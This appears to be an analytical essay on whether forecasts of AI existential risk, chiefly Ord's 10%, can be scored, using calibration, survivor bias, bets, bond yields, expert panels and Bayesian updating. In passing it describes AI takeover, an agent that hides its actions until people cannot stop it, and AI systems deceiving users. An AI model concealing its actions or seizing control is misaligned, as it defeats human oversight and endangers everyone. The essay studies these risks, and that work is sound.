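Cosmos Institute argues in *Not Even Wrong* that no outcome would show that a 30% estimate of AI doom was wrong. It concludes that such a number describes the speaker's state of mind and nothing about the world. It likewise argues that no observation could settle a dispute between someone who estimates 95% and someone who estimates 50%.

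Neither outcome would refute Ord's 10% estimate, but a single outcome can count heavily against a more confident forecast. Survival is ten times as probable at a 50% risk as at a 95% risk, so a safe century would favour the lower estimate by 10 to 1, which is substantial evidence. Ord's estimate expresses little confidence except that a catastrophe is unlikely.

A scorer would need many forecasts of 10% from the same forecaster to find out whether that number is well calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur, and it is a property of a whole series of forecasts. Brier gave an early example with 85 rain forecasts, grouped by stated probability. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but only half the time for forecasts of 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but was far too confident, and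 Brier suggested that he adjust his scale.

Brier also warned that calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Brier wanted forecasters without skill to use that frequency, but there is no such frequency for an AI catastrophe.

A scorer can work out how many occasions it would take to separate Ord from the sceptic. Suppose there were a supply of independent events, all comparable, and each had either a 10% chance or a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Every catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 10, and every safe outcome multiplies the odds in favour of 1% by 1.1. The average evidence per event, in logarithms, is:

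If 10% is true: 0.1 × ln 10 − 0.9 × ln 1.1 ≈ 0.144

If 1% is true: 0.99 × ln 1.1 − 0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.071

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 21 events on average if 10% is true and about 42 if 1% is true. Bad luck could easily make it take longer. Even if 10% were true, there is a 36% chance that 21 events would include at most one catastrophe. One catastrophe would barely favour 10%, and none would favour 1%.

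If each event were a century like the one in Ord's estimate, the test would need 21 or 42 centuries. Waiting that long wouldn't work, because an existential catastrophe can happen to humanity at most once. The test would need dozens of separate civilisations, each building AI independently.

Errors in small probabilities are harder still to detect by scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with the true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never goes below 1%. By their calculation, a scorer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the truthful forecaster score better.

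Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh the small gap in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99% of them. Roughly a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either score, and about a thousand of those would concern events rarer than 1%. Nobody has a thousand comparable questions about existential risk, so the practical conclusion still holds. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) proves a related result about forecasts of quantities, such as the size of a loss. Two such forecasts can differ by any amount in how they treat extreme values, and no proper score is guaranteed to detect the difference.

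This problem is worse for the sceptics than for Ord. A few dozen comparable events, if they existed, would be enough to test his 10%, but distinguishing 0.38% from Fodor's 0.0005% would take many hundreds.

### Scoring the whole table

Ord's Table 6.1 lists eleven separate risks besides the totals, and a scorer could grade him on all of them together. His figures imply about an 82% chance that none of them happens. If none does, his average Brier score would be 0.0011, which is excellent, but a person who wrote zero in every row would do better, with a perfect score of 0.

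A rival who divided every entry by ten would beat Ord by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, barely above the 1.1 from the AI row alone. AI would account for 79% of the total penalty. The rows for asteroids, supervolcanoes and stars would add almost nothing, because their probabilities are so small that nearly every forecaster would say "no".

The table could never provide a calibration record. At most one row can come true, because once one risk has destroyed humanity's potential, another cannot do so again. The risks also depend on one another, since a badly governed world might make war, pandemics and unaligned AI all more likely. And accuracy on one row would be little evidence of accuracy on another. If astronomers confirmed Ord's asteroid figure to several decimal places, for example, his judgement about AI would be no more or less credible.

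A long record of forecasts on shorter-term questions would help somewhat in judging Ord's estimate, but he doesn't have one. Cosmos Institute objects that even perfect calibration on elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented event. That seems too strong, because such a record would at least show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates danger, although not whether they understand how AI systems behave.

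### When only survivors keep score

Everything so far assumes that somebody records the outcome whichever way it goes. If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody does. Suppose that scores exist only in the worlds where people survive. The first term of the Brier formula disappears, and the score a forecaster expects is:

E(p) = (1 − q)p²

This is smallest at p = 0, whatever q is. The rule is no longer proper, because someone who thinks doom is 90% likely and someone who thinks it is 1% likely would both get their best expected score by reporting 0%. Switching to the log score doesn't help, because its infinite penalty for wrongly reporting zero applies only in worlds where nobody is left to score the forecast. Users of forecasting sites have joked about entering low probabilities on extinction questions for this reason.

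*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) examines the opposite mistake, judging forecasters only after a disaster. It cites the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public, and the scientists were acquitted in 2015. In a simulation, the paper compares an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Scoring only disasters therefore rewards people for always predicting one, while the reverse bias arises when only survivors can keep score, since they will never see a forecast of no disaster fail.

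The same paper sets out a result that covers both cases. When a scorer multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best report is no longer the forecaster's belief. It is her belief multiplied by the weights and rescaled to add up to 1. For AI, the weight on a catastrophe is the chance r that somebody will still be there, and free, to record it. The best report is then:

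p = rq / (rq + 1 − q)

For a true credence of 10%, this gives 5.3% if half of all catastrophes would leave a record and 1.1% if a tenth would. A person who agreed with Ord would then do best by giving almost the same number as his sceptic. r may not be zero, because a catastrophe in Ord's sense could leave survivors. But people living under an AI that had taken control might not be free to publish its failures, and they would have little reason to score old forecasts.

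Statistical methods for missing outcomes usually assume that whatever cut the record short was unconnected with the result. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) covers forecasts of whether a task will succeed, when some attempts run out of steps or computing budget before the outcome is known. Its method assumes that, given everything observed up to that point, the interruption carries no further information about the eventual outcome. Extinction breaks this assumption completely, because the event being forecast is what ends the record.

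How much this distorts real forecasts is unclear. Ord has not been offered a prize for a good score, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters give little thought to scores they will not live to see. The distortion is easier to see in how people read history. Every past prediction of human extinction that anyone can look up has turned out to be false, and that would be so however well founded the predictions were.

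### What a record of survival can show

A year before his book came out, Ord worked on whether survivors can learn anything from their own survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of *Homo sapiens* to put a limit on natural risks, as his book does, and asked whether the argument fails because only survivors can make it.

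The basic model gives extinction a constant rate μ per year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Surviving 200,000 years is about a million times less probable at a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year than at a negligible rate, and ten times less probable at a rate of 1 in 87,000. If we count instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the bound at which survival is ten times less probable falls to 1 in 870,000 per year. That is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risks in his table.

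They then tested for observer selection, the bias that arises when the people collecting the data could exist only if the data came out a certain way. They added a step to the model in which a species takes time to develop the ability to study its own past, and varied how that step occurs. If it happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias stays small however slow the rate. The million-to-one bound rises by a factor of about 1.2 and the ten-to-one bound by a factor of less than 2.

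In a dangerous world, observers would have short histories. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and they would have survived for about 1,000 years by then. Humans have survived for 200,000 years, which would be very surprising in such a world.

The argument fails if science could not have arisen until humans had existed for nearly 200,000 years, because every observer would then find a long history behind them, whatever the danger had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because it requires near certainty that no early humans could have developed faster. They point to evidence of artwork and advanced tools in Africa as much as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. They also found that their bounds fit records that don't depend on human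 survival, including the extinction rates of other mammals, the lifespans of other human species and the frequency of mass extinctions. Eruptions above a certain size are more frequent than the most conservative bound, but they probably do not threaten extinction, since the largest of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, left little sign of other species dying out.

None of this applies to AI, because the bounds hold only for dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. The 200,000 years without an AI catastrophe are no evidence about machines that did not exist then. People would have to survive alongside such machines for about 22 centuries before their survival was ten times less likely under a steady risk of 10% per century than under no risk.

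Observer selection is less of a problem for AI than the missing scores might suggest. The fixed-time version of the model leaves out the years before observers appeared and counts the later years in full. People were keeping records long before they built AI, so survivors in 2120 could treat their safe century as ordinary evidence. That evidence would be weak, with a ratio of 1.1, and the few years of survival since 2020 are weaker evidence still.

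For human-made risks in general, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall had to use a different kind of argument. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their most conservative bound on natural extinction. They admit that this argument is far more speculative than their work on natural risks. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both judgements, like Ord's 10%.

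## Ways to grade the forecast without waiting for the outcome

A century without an AI catastrophe would favour the 1% sceptic over Ord by only 1.1 to 1, and few people now alive will live to see its end. Economists and forecasting researchers have therefore looked for earlier measures, such as the bets people will accept, the views of other forecasters, and a forecaster's record on nearer events. A grade on any of these is evidence about Ord's 10% only to the extent that the measure is connected to the catastrophe.

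### Bets and interest rates

A pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on the end of the world can't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher far more pessimistic about AI than Ord, avoided this problem by having the optimist pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime, so he benefits from the bet even if he is right.

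The bet is a loan that the borrower need not repay if the world ends. Doubling the money over thirteen years is a real return of about 5.5% a year. If Caplan could have earned 2% elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so the bet was worth taking if he put the chance of repayment above 129/200, or about 65%. On the same assumption, it favoured Yudkowsky only if the chance of doom before 2030 was above 35%.

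Ord's risk by 2030 is a small part of his 10%, so somebody who agreed with him should have taken Caplan's side of the bet. If Caplan collects, that will be evidence against Yudkowsky's view but almost none about Ord's estimate. The bet also covers a narrower event than Ord's estimate, because Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a takeover if biological humans still lived on the Earth's surface. And Yudkowsky's side would suit anyone who needed cash and could otherwise borrow only at 8% above inflation, whatever they thought about AI.

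A prepaid bet at Ord's odds would have to run to the end of 2120, which is 94 years from the end of 2026. To make up for a 10% chance of losing everything, the lender would want extra interest x each year, where:

(1 + x)^94 = 1/0.9, so x ≈ 0.0011

A lender who accepted Ord's one-in-ten estimate would want about 0.11 percentage points of extra interest a year on a 100-year loan to cover the risk of catastrophe. A lender who put the risk at 1% would want about 0.01 points. Both would add far more than the 0.1-point difference to cover the risk of ordinary default, so the loan's interest rate would reveal little about which estimate the lender held.

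Governments are relatively safe borrowers, and investors price long-term loans to them every day. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that this price carries information about AI. People save less if they expect to be much richer later or to be dead, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. So if investors expected very powerful AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise whether they expected it to go well or badly. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years.

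Economists usually write the connection like this:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how strongly people dislike uneven consumption across years. Ord's 10%, spread evenly over a century, makes δ about 0.11 percentage points. If γ is 1, a rise of 0.11 points in expected yearly growth would move the rate just as much. The yield on ten-year US inflation-linked bonds rose by more than three points between 2021 and 2023, roughly thirty times as much, and inflation and central-bank policy explain most of that rise.

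The effect would be larger if investors expected the danger to be concentrated in a short period. If the whole 10% fell between 2040 and 2060, δ would be about 0.53 points a year over those years, which would add a little under 0.3 points a year to the return on a thirty-year bond bought in 2026. That is still too small to distinguish from the other influences on bond yields.

If investors shared Ord's beliefs, interest rates would be higher mainly because of expected growth. He gives a 40% chance that agents outperforming people arrive this century and humanity stays in charge. If such agents made the economy grow even a few percentage points faster, that would affect rates many times more than the risk of catastrophe would. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors don't expect such agents soon, but hardly any evidence about the 1 in 5 chance of losing control afterwards. Rates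 also reflect the views of investors, most of whom may never have thought about the question. And if an AI took control but kept the economy running, bondholders might still be repaid.

### Grading forecasters on one another

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, grades forecasters against other people's opinions instead of the outcome. Each forecaster gives her own probability and predicts the median answer of another group. Researchers can check the prediction as soon as the other group has answered. The idea is that if the other group is skilled and trying hard to be right, a forecaster's best guess about its answer is her best guess about the truth. This gives her a reason to think carefully about a question that nobody will settle in her lifetime.

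The XPT used this method for every question with a deadline after 2030. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to participants who predicted the others' forecasts well and wrote persuasive reasons for their own.

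The evidence that reciprocal scores track accuracy comes from short-range questions. Ezra Karger, now the institute's research director, and colleagues proposed the method in 2021. They reported that, on questions with checkable answers, forecasters rewarded for their reciprocal scores were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy. Hadshar also reports a correlation between reciprocal scores and short-range accuracy, but says nobody knows whether it extends to long-range forecasts. She calls the method too new for firm conclusions.

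If the correlation did extend that far, it would count against Ord's estimate. In the XPT, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, but the median among the five AI experts in the top fifth of reciprocal scores was 0.24%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and the median among the sixteen with the highest reciprocal scores was 0.088%.

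But a group can be wrong together. Let q be the probability that a perfectly informed person would give, and let b be an error that both groups share, so that the other group's median is q + b. A forecaster who predicts p gets a penalty of:

(p − (q + b))²

A forecaster's best prediction of the other group's estimate is q + b, the right figure plus the error the groups share. Suppose the right figure is 10% and both groups have settled on 1%. A person who believes 10% and knows how the others think will predict 1% and score perfectly. A person who believes 1% and knows nothing about the others' views will also score perfectly if she assumes they agree with her. A third person, who believes 10% and makes the same assumption, will predict 10% and score badly, although she is the only one of the three who both believes the right figure and states it.

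People tend to assume that others share their opinions, so anyone whose own view lies near the group's median has an advantage in predicting it. This could account for much of the link between high reciprocal scores and low risk estimates, even if the forecasters were equally insightful. Hadshar's breakdown of the scores fits this explanation. The superforecasters beat the experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know one another's views because they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

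The method has a more basic problem in Ord's case, because he gave his own probability and did not predict anyone else's. If a scorer still treated his 10% as a guess at the XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100, it would be two percentage points from the AI experts' median and eight from the superforecasters', so his grade would depend almost entirely on which group the scorer picked.

### Comparing the 10% with expert panels

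A scorer can also skip the incentives and look directly at what panels of informed people believe. The institute has two sets of such figures, one from the XPT and one from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP as a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about how fast AI improves. The table gives medians for the XPT's two events, extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) and catastrophe (over 10% of people dead within five years).

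| Forecasters and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
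| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ord's 10% estimate runs to 2120, which probably implies about 8% or 9% by 2100. That is below the 12% the XPT's AI experts gave for a catastrophe and nearly three times their figure for extinction. It is about four times the superforecasters' catastrophe figure and more than twenty times their extinction figure. Neither event includes a takeover that leaves people alive, which is central to Ord's estimate.

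The 10% that LEAP's experts gave under rapid progress is comparable to Ord's second factor, 1 in 5, rather than to his overall 1 in 10. The institute's rapid scenario has AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, which is close to the condition in that factor. With no assumption about progress, the experts gave 5%, which is comparable to the 8% or 9%. In both comparisons, the median LEAP expert's figure is roughly half of Ord's, which is within his factor of 3.

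The panel's timelines support the same conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Dividing the panel's 5% median risk by that 80% is crude, but it suggests a risk of about 6% if such AI arrives. LEAP's experts are thus much more confident than Ord that it will arrive and much less worried about what happens afterwards.

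The XPT's superforecasters gave lower figures than Ord for both factors in 2022. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which the survey defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation. If it arrived, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. Allowing another century raised these figures to 3% and 7%. Ord and the superforecasters therefore differ most on the danger once AGI exists, although some of that gap comes from the survey asking only about extinction.

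LEAP's first survey also shows how easily a panel's answer can be misreported. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts to predict what share of the panel would choose each description in December 2030. The report initially presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute changed the wording after critics objected, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes the correction, which says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. An expert could expect that 23% and still be nearly certain that most of the panel will choose something slower. So multiplying the 10% risk under rapid progress by 23% would not show how much of the total risk comes from that scenario.

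The experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, but the two figures come from different people, so the drop doesn't show that experts became less worried. The 12% comes from only 30 AI experts, and the XPT's experts as a whole were an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of them dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that experts who agree to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world are probably more open than most people to that idea and other strange ones. Ord comes from the same movement, so the closeness of his estimate to theirs partly reflects agreement among acquaintances.

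Another problem is that few forecasters changed their minds during the XPT, despite the payments for persuasion. Participants later described the work as slow and rather lonely. One spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast about pandemics, and said that feedback on a forecast often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. If the two groups had converged, their shared answer would have been a better standard for grading Ord's estimate than either group's median.

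People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that AI estimates partly reflect a general feeling about how fragile the world is, and Ord's may too. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree about the ratios between risks and differ only about their size. That is roughly right for nuclear war, which Ord puts at ten times all natural risks and the superforecasters put at seventeen times in their extinction figures. But it isn't right for AI, which Ord puts at a hundred times nuclear war and the superforecasters put at only five times.

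When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, superforecasters and experts did agree that AI should get the largest share.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nobody knows how to get good forecasts from people when the probabilities are very low, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. He compared the project to the surveys of professional forecasters that economists have run since the 1960s to track expected inflation, which give policy debates a starting point. But economists can check those surveys against actual inflation within a few years. LEAP's forecasts for 2100, like Ord's, can't be checked for decades, and a gap of 3 percentage points between them would be no evidence of which was closer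 to the truth.

### Records on questions that have been settled

The XPT also contained dozens of shorter-range questions. Its organisers wanted forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 from the same people, so that researchers in later decades could check whether the forecasters who were more accurate on early questions were also more accurate on late ones. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first accuracy results in September 2025.

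The most striking question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had solved enough of that year's problems to earn a gold medal. Three years earlier, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. The result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, though they too had thought it very unlikely. A century without catastrophe would favour Ord's sceptic over Ord by only 1.1 to 1. Across four AI questions, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

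Across all the settled questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters, so the results don't settle whether to trust the experts, whose risk estimates are closer to Ord's, over the superforecasters. The institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their long-run view of AI risk. However, there were not many questions, and the AI ones were not independent, since the same advances in training raised the scores on all of them. A moderate link could therefore have gone unnoticed.

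Later evidence suggests that the superforecasters' errors about AI extended beyond one contest. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months mostly took six to eighteen. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which had warned about AI since before Ord's book, but he also marks down his own 2025 forecasts for being too slow.

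Other forecasters with good records have given figures well above the XPT superforecasters' medians. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that some of the strongest performers in a 2023 forecasting contest, including a small team called Samotsvety, were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. He admitted that the sample was tiny and that he had chosen it partly because it fitted his views. Samotsvety's thirteen forecasters had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, provided that no other catastrophe came first. Their question is closer to Ord's than either XPT wording, and their estimate is more than twice his.

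A good record of predicting AI's olympiad results and test scores shows that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, which bears on the first factor in Ord's 10%. None of the settled questions came close to testing whether people can keep control of agents more capable than themselves, so someone could have predicted every benchmark result since 2022 and still be wrong by a factor of ten about Ord's 1 in 5.

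### Forecasting smaller disasters

Forecasters can get closer to Ord's subject by predicting AI disasters that people would survive to score. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, which could be scored within a decade.

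Cybercrime losses could provide evidence sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's experts expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion. Grading these forecasts still requires deciding which scenario came true, and the scenarios describe the state of AI in 2030. Losses of $31 billion in 2026 would fit the rapid forecast, but the FBI figure could also rise because more victims report their losses.

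In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the project's web page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web for itself every week and submits a probability with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median. The forecasts cover a range of harms, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, up to the death of a tenth of humanity.

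On 10 September 2026 the models' median chance of AI causing a catastrophe of that largest kind was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figure for 2100 is higher than LEAP's 5% and Ord's 8% or 9%, although the event the models forecast excludes bloodless takeovers. These forecasts imply a risk of about 0.3% a year from 2030 to 2050 and half that for the rest of the century. AI accounts for almost two-thirds of the models' 19% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, close to its three-fifths share of Ord's total.

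Tim Harford, an economist and newspaper columnist who doubts that swapping estimates of doom is much use, sees one advantage in this approach. People can observe smaller losses of money or life and may learn something from them about larger ones. Seismologists do this with earthquakes. Each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes rarer by a roughly constant factor, so a few decades of small tremors give a fair idea of how often a great earthquake should occur. If AI disasters followed a similar pattern, a record of billion-dollar accidents would eventually show whether the forecasters were calibrated, and researchers could extrapolate from it to estimate the chance of something far worse.

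Ord's main scenario may not lie on that curve. A blackout from faulty software and a seizure of power by a capable agent have different causes, so counting blackouts gives little idea of how likely a seizure is. The experts in LEAP's survey expected the smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. In Ord's account, the dangerous agent hides its actions until people can no longer stop it, so there might be few or no minor incidents of the relevant kind before the major one. Twenty quiet years would then be much weaker evidence of safety than they would be for earthquakes. Frequent small disasters could even lower the risk, if they frightened governments into acting. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected a warning event to lead to protective laws before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity.

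The case for taking the models seriously as forecasters rests on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill, where a model first matched the superforecasters in July 2026. Its questions settle fairly quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions but have struggled with conditional ones, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. When the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the models then available did significantly worse on them. Experts consulted for the post thought AI forecasters had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters.

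AIRO uses such conditional questions to connect risk with progress in AI. The models forecast the best score that any AI will have six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests. They then estimate how the risk would change if progress were faster. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. AI forecasters have been weakest on this type of question, which asks what would follow from faster progress.

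The four models are also less independent than four forecasters should be. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all were trained on much the same text, which surely includes discussions of Ord's table. Their forecasts for 2050 still range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If the median stays near Ord's figure, that isn't much support for his estimate, because the models' forecasts may partly derive from it.

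AIRO includes a question on "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which is closer to Ord's definition than any count of deaths, but it will be as hard to settle as his own forecast. The models' forecast for the capabilities index will be easier to check. Their median for 10 March 2027 was 176, and anyone can look up the score on that day.

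## Evidence that should move the estimate before 2100

If the score on the capabilities index turns out higher in March 2027 than the AI models forecast, someone who shares Ord's 10% estimate will have to decide whether the faster progress should change it. That depends on how much more probable such progress would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Most news about AI is almost as probable either way, so it should move the estimate less than the headlines suggest.

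### Updating by odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, is simplest when it uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If something happens that is twice as probable on the way to a catastrophe as it would be otherwise, the odds become 2 to 9, which is about 18%. Larger moves need these ratios:

| Move from 10% to | New odds | Likelihood ratio needed |
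|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1/11 |
| 1 in 30 | 1 to 29 | about 1/3 |
| 1 in 3 | 1 to 2 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 81 |

Ord remarks that little evidence separates him from a sceptic at 1 in 100. Moving from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. Each head is twice as probable if the coin is two-headed, so three heads in a row give a ratio of 8 and four give 16. Ord is right by that standard, because four tosses of a coin are not much evidence.

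Evidence about AI is harder to combine than coin tosses because the news is seldom independent. Six independent pieces of news with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 11.4. But if two companies train their systems in similar ways and both systems start to deceive their users, the second case adds little to the first. Some news is also reassuring, and an item with a ratio of 1/1.5 cancels a worrying one with a ratio of 1.5.

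### Why a credence should equal its expected future value

The sceptic also has to consider how likely she is to meet evidence with a ratio of 11. Her present belief limits the answer, because a credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, each weighted by its chance of coming about. Suppose she puts the risk at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious warning will appear by 2040, which would raise her estimate to 40%. Otherwise it would fall to 2.5%:

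0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% + 2% = 10%

If the average came to 15%, she would expect to learn that her present figure was too low, so she should raise it now. In the example, the warning is 80% probable if a catastrophe is coming and about 13% probable if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 6.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 draft report put the risk from power-seeking AI at 5% by 2070, explains this rule in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He points out that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her views will move, contrary to a common belief. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. She can't adopt that extra confidence in advance, because there is a 1% chance that her credence will fall to zero. The rule requires only that the average of her possible future credences, weighted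 by their probabilities, equal her current one. In the example above, there is an 80% chance that the forecaster will become less worried, even though her current estimate is exactly right given what she believes now.

Under the rule, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her credence will grow to x times its current value. Somebody at 10% can give at most a 20% chance to ever reaching 50%, but up to a 91% chance to sinking to 1%. The sceptic at 1% must be at least 90% sure that she will never agree with Ord. A small amount of evidence would bring her to his estimate, but she must think she is very unlikely to come across it.

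Carlsmith found that he had broken the rule himself. He had put a 65% chance on advanced, agentic AI systems by 2070, so his 5% implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe once such systems existed. But he expected to be far more frightened than that if he actually faced machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his estimate soon after the report came out. Anyone who adopts Ord's 1 in 5 can ask whether they would still say 20% with such a system in front of them.

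Defending an old estimate for the sake of consistency would be a mistake. People don't work out in advance what they would believe after every possible event, and Carlsmith thinks his 5% may simply have been wrong. He warns against refusing to move from a tiny probability to 20% just because one's earlier self thought such a change almost impossible. The rule is more useful beforehand, as a check on whether today's estimate already reflects what a person expects to see.

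### The chance that such AI arrives

The first half of Ord's calculation was a 1 in 2 chance of AI that outperforms people in almost every task within the century, which now looks low. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both their groups for the chance, by 2100, of AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median was 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is now 2038.

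Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance by 2120 is 95%, and that Ord's 1 in 5 stays where it was:

0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

To keep the total at 10%, the second factor would have to fall by almost half:

0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105

Both totals, 19% and 10%, are within the factor-of-3 margin of error Ord gave his estimate, so the biggest change in expert opinion since his book would not move it outside that margin. The 95% may also be too high, since some of the sceptics argued that a long tail of tasks would still need people, and that AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do severe harm.

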